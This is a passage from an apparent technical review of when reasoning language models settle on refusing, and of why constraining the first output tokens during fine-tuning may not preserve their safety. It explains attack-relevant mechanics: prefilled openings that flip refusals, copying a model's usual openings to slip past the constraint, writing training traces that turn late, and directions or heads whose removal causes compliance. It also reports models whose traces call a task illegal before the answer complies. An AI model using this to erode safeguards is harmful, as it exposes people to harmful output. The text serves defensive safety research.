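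Some of this drop would appear even if the trace had no influence, because five answers often miss a rare outcome that shows up among 25. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, this effect alone lowers the measured spread by roughly a third. It could therefore explain a good part of the change in Qwen3-8B, but not the change in GPT-OSS-20B. It also can't explain cases like one request about identity theft, where two of five traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B each led to full compliance in all ten answers and the other three led to a refusal every time.

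The spread over all answers averages only 0.045 in GPT-OSS-20B, so for most requests the outcome hardly varies from one trace to another. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the trace is irrelevant, since a model could reach the same conclusion through different reasoning.

Ri and colleagues used a cruder test, switching the reasoning trace off. They sampled 32 answers per request with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

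*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) likewise reports that Qwen3 gave more harmful answers when it thought first, in a test on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of requests disguised to get past refusals. The share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. In *SafeChain* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 models were safest when they skipped the reasoning trace, but forcing them to think for longer than usual also made them safer than the default.

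The reasoning trace changes the outcome for a minority of requests, toward refusal in some models and toward compliance in others. For the rest, the prompt may determine the outcome before the trace starts.

### Where along the trace the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues next chose requests where the trace clearly determined the answer. They required a spread of at least 0.43 among all answers to a request, close to the maximum of 0.5, and an average spread of at most 0.03 among answers from the same trace. To locate the change, they used 32 such requests each for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

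1. Split a trace into sentences.
2. Keep only the request, then the request and the first sentence, then the first two sentences, and so on to the end.
3. From each of these starting points, let the model write the rest of the trace and a final answer ten times.
4. Score the ten answers and compute their spread. A small spread means that the text so far has largely fixed the outcome.

In the DeepSeek model, the spread fell sharply within the first few sentences and stayed low. In many cases it collapsed after the first sentence, and small differences in that sentence's wording could determine whether the model refused or complied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread shrank gradually over the whole trace.

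This is the most direct evidence on when either model decides whether to refuse, because the model finishes its reasoning from each point. But it covers few requests, and the set differs between the two models. The published examples for the DeepSeek model include a tutorial on identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger feelings of self-harm. GPT-OSS-20B consistently refuses most plainly harmful requests, so the selection leaves requests on which reasonable people could disagree. It may need more of its trace to decide on these simply because they are harder to judge. Yamaguchi and colleagues add that the models differ in size as well as training, so they can't attribute the contrast to training alone.

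Ri and colleagues studied a much larger and less selective set of requests. Their harmful set has 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and 500 about national security and public safety from a benchmark called FORTRESS. Their harmless set has 2,885 requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each request they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut trace. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, then

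continuation variance = the average over traces of 4 × q × (1 − q).

Continuation variance is 0 when all the answers from a cut trace agree and 1 when they divide evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875, because groups of eight answers would not always divide evenly. In all four models, the variance was below 0.2 when the trace was cut at 20%, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the trace.

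An average of 0.2 could mean that about 95% of the answers from every cut trace agreed. It could also mean that roughly a fifth of the cut traces were still undecided, with their answers split evenly, while the rest had settled completely.

Another reason for caution about the 20% figure is that it was the shortest cut Ri and colleagues tested with this measure. The outcome may have settled long before that point, and for many requests it probably settled in the prompt.

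Second, the measure compares answers from the same cut with each other, not with the model's answers after a full trace. A model that always refused after 20% of its trace and always complied after all of it would score 0 at both points. Something like this seems to happen for some requests. When Ri and colleagues made models answer after different fractions of the trace, most models tended to comply more as the fraction grew, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Thinking beyond the natural end of the trace had little further effect. The first 20% of the trace therefore narrows the likely outcomes a great deal, but the rest still shifts some answers.

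*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model with the reasoning trace capped at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of mostly direct harmful requests, the attack success rate fell steadily as the cap got shorter and was lowest with no trace. On WildJailbreak, the rate stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only at extremely short lengths or with no trace.

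A few dozen tokens of reasoning produce most of the harm that a long trace does when the request is disguised, but much later tokens still add to the harm when the request is direct. A cap on reasoning forces the model to answer before it might have done so otherwise, so these results measure how much harm follows a short trace, not the point at which the model decides in an uninterrupted one.

### What the model's internal state predicts

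At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers it uses to predict the next token. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict from the hidden state at the first token of the trace whether the final answer would be a refusal.

They report the accuracy as AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen output that ends in refusal than to one that ends in compliance. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Across the four models, the probe reached 0.84 to 0.95. When it had to choose between refusal and compliance, its balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, was 76% to 88%.

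The first token's text had almost no predictive value. A similar probe given only that token scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on harmful and harmless requests together. The information therefore comes from the request, which the model has read by then. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the request. The probes did poorly at most positions but improved sharply near the end, just before the model begins to write.

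A probe can accurately predict refusal before any reasoning, even if the model has not yet decided. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten requests about weapons and one out of ten requests for insults. A probe that only recognizes the topic will be right nine times out of ten, even though which weapons request gets an answer still depends on the reasoning.

The hidden state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If five traces for the same request all begin with "Okay", the model computes the same state in all five, so the probe must make the same prediction for each, even if only some end in refusal. For the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, some traces always lead to refusal and others always to compliance, so something after the first token must determine the outcome.

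The weak result for the token's text has a similar limit. A word that opens nearly every trace doesn't help predict the outcome, but replacing it could still change the outcome. Wang and colleagues tested the Olmo-3-7B base model on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. When they made its output begin with a period, a paragraph break and "Okay", its refusals became more selective, closer to those of the versions trained to follow instructions or to reason. In their example, changing only the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" led the model straight into harmful instructions. A base model hasn't had the training that gives a reasoning model its usual opening, so the effect may not be the same size in a reasoning model.

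Intervening on hidden states can test whether a signal has any influence. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states over requests it consistently refused and over requests it consistently answered, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They removed that direction from the model's computation and tested 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

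| Model | Average score after removing the direction found at the end of the prompt | Average score after removing the direction found in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.294 | 0.888 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 |

Removing the signal at the end of the prompt causes considerable harmful compliance, so the signal helps cause refusal. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, removing the direction from the trace has a much larger effect. This fits a decision that forms in the first sentences of the trace rather than in the prompt, but the experiment can't establish the timing because the intervention acts on every token of the prompt and the output. The intervention also damages the models. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B couldn't finish 40% of its outputs, which count as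 0 in the average.

Probes can also predict outcomes from later points. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, cut traces after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and trained probes on the hidden states at the cuts. From the state after 20 sentences, a probe could predict whether an answer given up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Like the early probe of Ri and colleagues, this shows that the outcome is often predictable well in advance, but it does not rule out that later sentences can change it.

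### Deliberation that changes nothing

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. A model may write that a request is illegal, suggest a harmless interpretation, then return to the legal problem. To find out whether such reversals affect the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 requests, half of them harmful. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labeled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral, and the study used the majority label.

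Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained a change from one leaning to the other. For each change, Ri and colleagues cut the trace before and after it and sampled 100 final answers at both points. The refusal rate did not differ statistically significantly in 71% to 92% of cases. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the outcome was nearly settled when the text changed. Changes with a significant effect nearly always moved the refusal rate in the direction of the new text, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

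Results from Chan and colleagues also suggest that the reasoning text is an unreliable guide to whether an answer will be safe. They tested ways to predict the safety of the reasoning model s1.1-7B's answers to StrongREJECT requests. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right. A probe on hidden states scored 69.1, and no text-based method in the same test scored above 52.1. In one example, the model writes in its trace that the task is illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gives the instructions in its answer.

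Refusals do come with more safety reasoning. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified the sentences in Qwen3-1.7B's traces on harmful requests. Safety-related text made up 25% to 55% of the trace when the model refused and 6% to 27% when it complied, depending on the set of requests. They take this as evidence that harder attacks require more safety reasoning. The numbers are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that a trace already heading toward a refusal spends more sentences on the reasons for it. The before-and-after test of Ri and colleagues can distinguish these explanations, and its results support the second for most reversals.

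### The drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a very different pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to give each hidden state a refusal score and tracked the score from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In reasoning models with weak safety training, the score for harmful requests rose gradually, stayed high through much of the trace and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the fixed marker that closes the trace. Yin and colleagues named this drop the "refusal cliff". Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and the score sometimes rose at the end.

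Yin and colleagues traced the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Every layer has many of them. They fed the probe each head's output at the position of the drop, one head at a time, to see whether that head pushed toward refusal or away from it. Most heads had little effect, but a small number pushed strongly away from refusal.

Yin and colleagues then set the output of those heads to zero. Removing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had rates of 32.0% and 31.2% on JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks used. Removing many more heads can make a model produce broken text, and the researchers warn that the intervention could also harm its performance on other tasks.

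The experiment with the heads is good evidence that suppression contributes to harmful answers, but it doesn't show that the suppression happens only at the end, or that these models are on course to refuse until then. In the formula that Yin and colleagues give, the scaling applies to a head's output at every token, so removing a head can also change what the model writes in its trace.

The high score in the middle of the trace is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered, but not on harmful requests that it complied with. A high score may therefore mean that the model has detected something harmful in the text, not that it is about to refuse. The training examples also came only from the final token before the answer, so the probe may work less well at other positions. The drop is more trustworthy because it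 occurs at that final token.

Like others, Yin and colleagues found that models refused more often when their traces were cut short and they went straight to the answer. The drop at the end of the trace was also smaller. If the closing marker alone caused the drop, shortening the trace before it should make little difference, so the content of the trace must contribute.

### Why the results differ

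DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B seems to decide whether to refuse in its first sentences according to Yamaguchi and colleagues, and at the last tokens according to Yin and colleagues. Both can be correct. Even if a trace opens in a way that nearly always leads to compliance, the refusal score may stay high because the model still registers the subject as harmful, then fall when the answer starts. The probe would then detect the outcome only at the drop, although the opening had already made it likely.

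To show that a model decides at the end, researchers would have to regenerate its outputs from shortly before the drop and find that refusals and compliance were both still common. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a similar test, sentence by sentence, and found little variation left by that stage in the DeepSeek model. An early decision is therefore the better explanation for this model, at least on the 32 requests they tested.

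The choice of requests explains the apparent disagreement about GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which probably have a nearly certain outcome before the trace begins. This would produce a low average at the 20% cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately removed those requests and kept the few whose outcome varies between traces, and for these the outcome settled gradually. A model can therefore decide early on most requests and late on a few borderline ones.

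Training probably matters too. A distilled model learns to reproduce traces that another model wrote, and it may learn which openings go with which endings without learning to weigh the request in between. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the DeepSeek model decides early. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with deliberative alignment, which rewards reasoning about a policy, and this could give the later parts of its trace more influence. But distillation can't fully explain early signals. Ri and colleagues found that hidden states separate refusals from compliance well at the first token, poorly in the middle of the trace and well again at its end. They found this pattern in distilled models, in GPT-OSS-20B and in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which has additional reinforcement learning.

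The weak separation in the middle of a trace is another reason not to equate a signal with a decision. If hidden states continuously recorded the model's choice, a choice made early should remain visible throughout. A plausible explanation is that the last-layer state Ri and colleagues measured mostly serves to predict the next token. In the middle of a trace, the next token depends more on the current sentence than on the eventual answer.

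All of these experiments use open-weight models, most with 20 billion parameters or fewer. They don't establish when the largest current models decide whether to refuse, and the difference between GPT-OSS-20B and the distilled models is a good reason not to assume that the largest models follow the same pattern.

### From fractions of a trace to tokens

An early decision in a reasoning trace can be far from the first token. The first 20% of a 2,000-token trace is 400 tokens, 80 times the five positions that constrained fine-tuning restricts most strongly.

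Wei and colleagues measured the length of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench and StrataSword benchmarks.

| Requests | Trace length in tokens | First 20% of the trace | Share of the trace in five tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrataSword, explicit | 371 | 74 | 1.3% | 9% |
| SORRY-Bench, direct | 596 | 119 | 0.8% | 34% |
| StrataSword, indirect | 712 | 142 | 0.7% | 36% |
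| SORRY-Bench, with an attack | 743 | 149 | 0.7% | 50% |
| StrataSword, complex | 1,096 | 219 | 0.5% | 58% |

These traces are shorter than the 2,000 tokens in the example, but 20% of even the shortest trace is about 15 times as long as the five-token window. The requests that most often succeed also have the longest traces, so their 20% point comes at a later token.

Trace lengths vary widely around such averages. In *ReasoningShield* (2025), a set of unsafe reasoning traces ranged from almost no tokens to more than 3,000, and a substantial share had over 500. Ri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens, and fewer than 1% of the outputs reached that limit. The first 20% of a trace that long would end near token 3,300.

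Even when a model decides whether to refuse in its first sentence, the decision usually extends past the five-token window. Opening sentences in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests typically have 15 to 30 words, and five tokens cover only a phrase such as "Okay, so I'm".

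## Which tokens come first when a response opens with reasoning

The first five tokens of a reasoning model's output belong to its reasoning trace, not to its answer. Anyone applying a first-token constraint must therefore choose whether to protect the start of the trace, the start of the answer, or both.

Qi and colleagues number positions from the start of the output, so their formula protects the start of the reasoning trace if a trainer applies it unchanged. To protect the start of the answer, the trainer would count from the marker that closes the trace in each training example. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these two placements on a reasoning model under harmful fine-tuning. The available measurements come from unconstrained reasoning models and constrained chat models, so predictions about constrained reasoning models are inferred from the formula.

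### The opening of the trace

The trace's opening is worth protecting if its first few tokens separate traces that end in refusal from traces that end in compliance, and sometimes they do. Yamaguchi and colleagues collected opening sentences that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote in response to a request for lessons in identity theft and credit card fraud. They prefilled each sentence and let the model complete its trace and answer 15 times. They also tried the sentences on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. A score of 0 is a refusal and 1 is full compliance.

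| Start of the prefilled sentence | Average score, Llama-8B | Average score, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "Okay, so I came across this really concerning question…" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone…" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone could commit…" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
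| "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Count each common word, each comma and the "'m" in "I'm" as one token. "Okay, so someone" then parts from the other sentences at the fourth token, and "Okay, so I came" parts from "Okay, so I'm" at the fifth. Both differences fall inside a five-token window. But the three sentences that start with "Okay, so I'm" are identical through the tenth token. At the eleventh, one continues with "to" and scores 0.18, while another continues with "someone" and scores 0.98. (This is a hand count, and the model's tokenizer could place the splits slightly earlier or later.)

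An example with invented probabilities shows why the later split matters. Suppose the reference model starts with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how" 40% of the time, and otherwise with an opening that always leads to refusal, which scores 0. After "how", it writes "to" 75% of the time, with an average score of 0.18, and "someone" 25% of the time, with an average score of 0.98. Its overall average is 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.98), or about 0.15. If fine-tuning changes the split to 5% "to" and 95% "someone", the average rises to about 0.38, although the probabilities of the first five tokens haven't changed.

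Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the same test on other requests. Some of the response openings diverge within five tokens, and others don't. These scores are for the Llama-8B model, and the token positions were again counted by hand.

| Request | Opening with the lower score | Opening with the higher score | Token where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax website | "Okay, so the user is asking me…" (0.00) | "Okay, so I need to create…" (0.60) | 4 |
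| Insults about a classmate | "Okay, so I need to figure out how to respond…" (0.11) | "Okay, so I need to come up with…" (0.99) | 7 |
| Fake story about Donald Trump | "Okay, so I need to help this person…" (0.32) | "Okay, so I need to create…" (0.85) | 7 |
| Theft of personal information | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how to steal…" (0.48) | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might go…" (0.98) | 11 |

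Most sentences that lead to refusal describe a request from somebody else, while most that lead to compliance take on the task in the first person. This difference can appear at the fourth word or the tenth, so a five-token window will include it only some of the time. It is unclear how often, because Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests whose outcome depends heavily on the reasoning trace.

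The sentence that best signals whether a response will be safe may come even later. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 30 responses to harmful requests from a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 30 from a version with extra safety training. All 60 responses began by restating the request. In 26 of the first group and all 30 of the second, the next sentence indicated whether the response would be safe, for example by remarking that the request was concerning or by starting on the task. Since the restatement takes at least a sentence, the sentence after it almost certainly starts outside a five-token window.

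A restatement can also reveal the danger without leading to a refusal. Zhou and colleagues took 148 restatements from successful attacks on the safety-trained version and asked the same model to judge the original request from the restatement alone. It judged the request unsafe 80.4% of the time, though it had complied each time during the attacks.

Control tokens can shrink the window further. If the model writes the marker that opens the trace, instead of receiving it in the prompt, the marker takes at least one of the five positions.

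### Shared openings and hidden states

Constrained fine-tuning works on chat models partly because their refusals and harmful answers start with different words. A harmful opening is therefore unlikely at first, and the constraint limits the increase soon after training begins to make it more likely.

Reasoning traces lack this contrast. Yang and colleagues found that on harmful requests, the model's final layer gave "Okay" a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, with almost nothing left for other words. If a harmful training trace starts with "Okay", training can raise that token's probability at most 1.8-fold. Under the published settings, the token's weight never falls below 0.85, so the constraint barely affects it. An attacker could get the same effect on the next few tokens by copying openings that the model already writes.

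When harmful reasoning traces share an opening with traces that end in refusal, training on the harmful ones likely also changes what the model writes after that opening. For example, some traces that end in refusal begin with "Okay, so I'm trying to", and harmful traces may well begin the same way. Even if the original model nearly always refused after a given first sentence, the fine-tuned model might not. In a chat model, harmful answers don't begin with "I cannot", so training on them doesn't teach the model to continue that phrase with anything but a refusal.

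A constraint also preserves only as much safety as the reference model has. Before any fine-tuning, the two DeepSeek models that Yang and colleagues tested had attack success rates of 49.2% and 37.4% on StrongREJECT. Forcing the trace to begin with "Safety" lowered these to 20.1% and 4.5%. The first token can therefore have a large effect, but this intervention replaces the model's usual opening, whereas a first-token constraint would keep it.

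A constraint on output probabilities also doesn't directly constrain the hidden states that carry information about the decision. A model computes the probabilities at one position from its final-layer state, but later tokens attend only to the states of earlier layers at that position. Training can therefore change what those layers pass forward while leaving the probabilities of the first five tokens almost the same.

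This concern is realistic because Ri and colleagues found that the hidden state at the first trace token predicts refusal well, while the token itself hardly does. They also found that safety training on traces from other models made the early signal harder to read, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11. They didn't use a first-token constraint, so we don't know whether one would have prevented this change.

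### The opening of the final answer

Protecting the final answer, where a refusal has to appear, may not work if the trace is already heading toward compliance. The reference model is conditioned on the same preceding text as the model in training, including the trace, so it may favor a compliant opening too. The argument has three steps, with r for the trace and x for the request.

1. A fine-tuned model's chance of refusing is an average over all the traces it might write: P_θ(refuse | x) = Σᵣ P_θ(r | x) × P_θ(refuse | x, r).
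2. Assume that the answer's opening determines whether it is a refusal, and that the constraint works perfectly. The second factor then equals the reference model's chance of refusing after the same trace, P_ref(refuse | x, r).
3. Fine-tuning can still change the first factor, which is how often the model writes each trace. Suppose the reference model refuses with probability a after a cautious trace and b after a compliant one. If fine-tuning raises the share of compliant traces by d, the chance of refusing falls by d × (a − b).

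For example, suppose a is 0.98, b is 0.05, and fine-tuning raises the share of compliant traces from 10% to 90%. The refusal rate then falls from 89% to 14%, even though the KL divergence at the answer's opening is zero for every trace. If b were 0.90, the refusal rate would fall only from 97% to 91%. The constraint therefore protects well only if the reference model usually refuses even after a compliant trace.

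Individual training examples lead to the same conclusion. If the reference model already gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.8 after a compliant trace, even the strictest published setting leaves that word at least 78% of its normal weight.

Several measurements suggest that b is often low. For some of the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, all answers complied after one trace and all refused after another, so a was 1 and b was 0. Chat models similarly depend on preceding text. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Qi and colleagues used as a reference model, is vulnerable to prefilling.

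But a compliant trace doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for reasoning models, gives an example in which Qwen3-8B is asked how to get around drug detection. The model outlines detailed strategies in its trace but refuses in its final answer. A version of the model with its refusals removed gives the instructions in both its trace and its answer. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that b is above zero for at least some models.

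A more direct test is to supply the compliant trace. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a version in which the model continues from a flawed partial trace and a judge rates the final answer. A provider could run such a test on the reference model to get a rough estimate of b before relying on this placement.

The estimate would probably differ a good deal between models. In models with the refusal cliff that Yin and colleagues described, constraining the answer's opening would hold the fine-tuned model to the reference model's behavior after the drop in refusal. Constraining the answer's opening may work better in models without a cliff.

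*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* raises the same problem for chat models. Wang and colleagues warn that a reference model given a harmful training example has to continue from unsafe text, which may lower its confidence in the words typical of a refusal. Part of their method is to run the reference model again without the prompt and mix the two sets of predictions. In a test with 10% harmful training data, adding this step lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 51.5% to 10.5%.

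This is good evidence that a reference model's protection depends on its input. It is weaker evidence about harmful prefixes, because the second run omits the prompt but keeps the earlier response tokens. In a reasoning model, those tokens would include the entire trace, so the same correction would leave most of the compliant text in the input.

A closer equivalent would leave out the trace and have the reference model predict the answer directly from the request. This might restore a preference for refusing, but it would also hold back correct answers that the model could reach only by reasoning.

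The argument so far assumes that the training examples contain traces. But a customer may submit only requests and answers, and the provider may train on them with an empty trace. The reference model's context then contains only the request before the answer begins, so the constraint should work much as it does in a chat model. In normal use, however, the fine-tuned model would write a trace first, and its training would have constrained only answers with no trace before them.

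### Both openings

Constraining the first tokens of both the reasoning trace and the answer should protect more than constraining either alone, and it adds only five tightly constrained positions. The constraint on the trace covers outputs where the fourth or fifth token determines the outcome. The constraint on the answer helps when the reference model would refuse despite a compliant trace.

The constraints leave the tokens between the two windows free to change. In the identity theft example, "how to educate someone" and "how someone might" diverge after the first window ends. When the second window begins, the reference model has the whole trace as input and will probably comply if the trace does. Using both windows therefore can't prevent this kind of change, at least in a model whose answers follow its traces closely.

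### A wider window

Widening the window on the trace would cover more of the points where outcomes diverge. A window of about 20 to 40 tokens would usually include the first sentence, which often settles the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It would have to be somewhat wider to include the sentence after the restatement, which Zhou and colleagues found so informative. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome of the selected requests settles gradually over the whole trace, so the window would have to cover most of it.

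Traces also vary so much in length that no fixed number of tokens suits them all. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses 10,000 harmless examples from a dataset of distilled reasoning. Their outputs have a median length of 1,572 tokens and range from 202 to 25,127. A window of 314 tokens would cover 20% of the median output, all of the shortest and about 1% of the longest.

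The drawback is that fine-tuning on such data is meant to change the trace, and the constraint slows that change. Suppose the first word of a useful reasoning step has a probability of 0.01 under the reference model but appears half the time in the training data. By the time its probability reaches 0.5, the word's weight is about 0.0008 under the tight setting that Qi and colleagues use for tokens two to five. It is 0.25 under their moderate setting and 0.81 under the loose one for later tokens. The formula slows the learning of any unlikely word, even when the reasoning that follows is useful.

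Results from chat models support this concern. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost nearly all its math ability when Qi and colleagues applied the tight setting to every token, and even a constraint concentrated on the first few tokens can be expensive for some models. Wang and colleagues trained four chat models on grade-school math problems, with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and measured their math accuracy:

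| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.4% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 42.8% | 46.4% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 73.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The constraint eliminated the entire gain in Qwen, the one model that had much to learn from the data. The two larger models with little to gain did slightly better with the constraint. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but fine-tuning that teaches new reasoning resembles the Qwen case more than the others.

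The problem may be worse when the reference model is a chat model and fine-tuning is meant to turn it into a reasoning model. A chat model rarely begins with a trace marker or "Okay", so a tight constraint on the first tokens would work against the opening that fine-tuning is supposed to introduce. A trainer could avoid part of this by putting the marker in the prompt and counting response tokens from the one after it.

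A moderate constraint over the whole output is probably the most promising of the wider options, because it worked well for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But that model's math solutions are far shorter than a typical reasoning trace. Over thousands of tokens, a small loss of learning at each token could add up, and so could the small changes that a moderate constraint still allows.

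## Why a long trace gives fine-tuning more positions to shift

A constraint on the first five tokens leaves every later token free to change, and a reasoning model writes far more later tokens than a chat model does. Small changes at thousands of positions can add up to a large change in the whole output. But these changes make a model less safe only where they can still affect whether it refuses. The calculations in this section mostly use invented inputs, so they illustrate the argument and don't estimate the behavior of any real model.

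### How divergence adds up

KL divergence can compare two models' whole outputs as well as their next-token distributions. The chain rule connects the two:

D(P_θ ‖ P_ref) = Σₜ E[Dₜ]

Dₜ is the per-token KL divergence at position t, and E averages it over the partial outputs that the fine-tuned model writes up to that point. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove the rule in three steps in *Sparse but Critical*.

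1. Each model's probability for a whole output is a product with one factor per token. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore a sum with one term per token.
2. The whole-output divergence is the average of this logarithm over the fine-tuned model's outputs, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.
3. For a given partial output, averaging the term at position t over the possible next tokens gives Dₜ.

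Outputs differ in length, but the proof treats a finished output as repeating its end marker, which adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a constraint keeps the divergence at zero for the first five tokens, while the later tokens diverge by an average of 0.01 nats each. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) A 325-token output would then diverge by 3.2 nats in total, and a 5,000-token output by about 50. The five protected tokens make up 1.5% of the shorter output and 0.1% of the longer one.

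By a standard inequality, sorting outputs into harmful and other answers can't increase the divergence between two models. The total divergence therefore limits how much the attack success rate can change. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this rate from 1.5% to 88.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which requires an average divergence of at least 3.4 nats. Even a rise to 100% would require only 4.2. The short output in the example already allows almost enough divergence for safety to collapse, and the long one allows 50 nats, far more than needed.

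Length matters more because the same total change can be spread over more tokens. Spread evenly, a divergence of 3.4 nats is about 0.011 per token over 320 unprotected tokens, but only 0.0007 over 4,995. A defense that capped the divergence at every token would need a cap about 16 times lower to rule out the same collapse in the long output.

The summed divergence also includes changes unrelated to safety. For example, fine-tuning can teach a model to write "therefore" instead of "so" or to check its arithmetic more often.

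Real changes also don't spread evenly across positions. Meng and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 reasoning traces produced higher divergence across the whole response, with a peak near the start. Harmful fine-tuning also usually trains a model to imitate example answers, so this broader pattern is probably more relevant, though an attack with 100 examples is a much smaller intervention.

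### A small chance of turning at each sentence

A different model of the problem ignores divergence and follows the direction of the trace. Suppose a trace starts out cautious, each sentence has a chance p of turning it toward compliance, and a trace that has turned never turns back. After n sentences, the chance that it has turned is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 100 sentences, increasing p from 0.1% to 1% raises the total probability from about 10% to 63%. Even protecting the entire first sentence would lower that 63% by less than half a percentage point.

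These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Turned by the end, p = 0.1% | Turned by the end, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 sentences can turn the trace | 10% | 63% |
| Only the first 20 can | 2% | 18% |
| All 100 can, but a turned trace has a 5% chance of turning back at each sentence | 2% | 17% |

In the last case, a longer trace would add almost nothing, because turns in both directions soon balance out. Fine-tuning could also make turning back less likely, which would move the result back toward 63%.

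How much protecting the opening helps depends on how the risk varies along the trace. If fine-tuning gives the first sentence a 50% chance of turning and leaves each of the other 99 at 0.1%, about 55% of traces turn. Restoring the first sentence to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, even with no protection for the other 99.

The available measurements don't support a constant chance of turning at each sentence for every model. If that chance were always 1%, a trace that was still cautious after 20 of its 100 sentences would have a 55% chance of turning later, so among ten completions from that point, almost always some would turn and some wouldn't. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little variation that late in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but found that GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually.

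The DeepSeek result describes the model only before harmful fine-tuning. At 0.1% per sentence, the chance of turning after sentence 20 is 8%, and ten completions would often include no such turn. Fine-tuning could raise a risk that was too small to notice in the original model. An attacker could also write training traces that begin cautiously and turn late, which might move the decision point.

### Number of positions and influence per position

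A later position helps an attacker only if it can still change the outcome. To make this precise, let R(s) be the chance that the reference model ends in a refusal when it continues from a partial output s. A standard identity from reinforcement learning divides the change in the refusal rate among the positions:

P_θ(refuse | x) − P_ref(refuse | x) = Σₜ E[ Σᵥ (P_θ(v | x, s) − P_ref(v | x, s)) × R(s, v) ]

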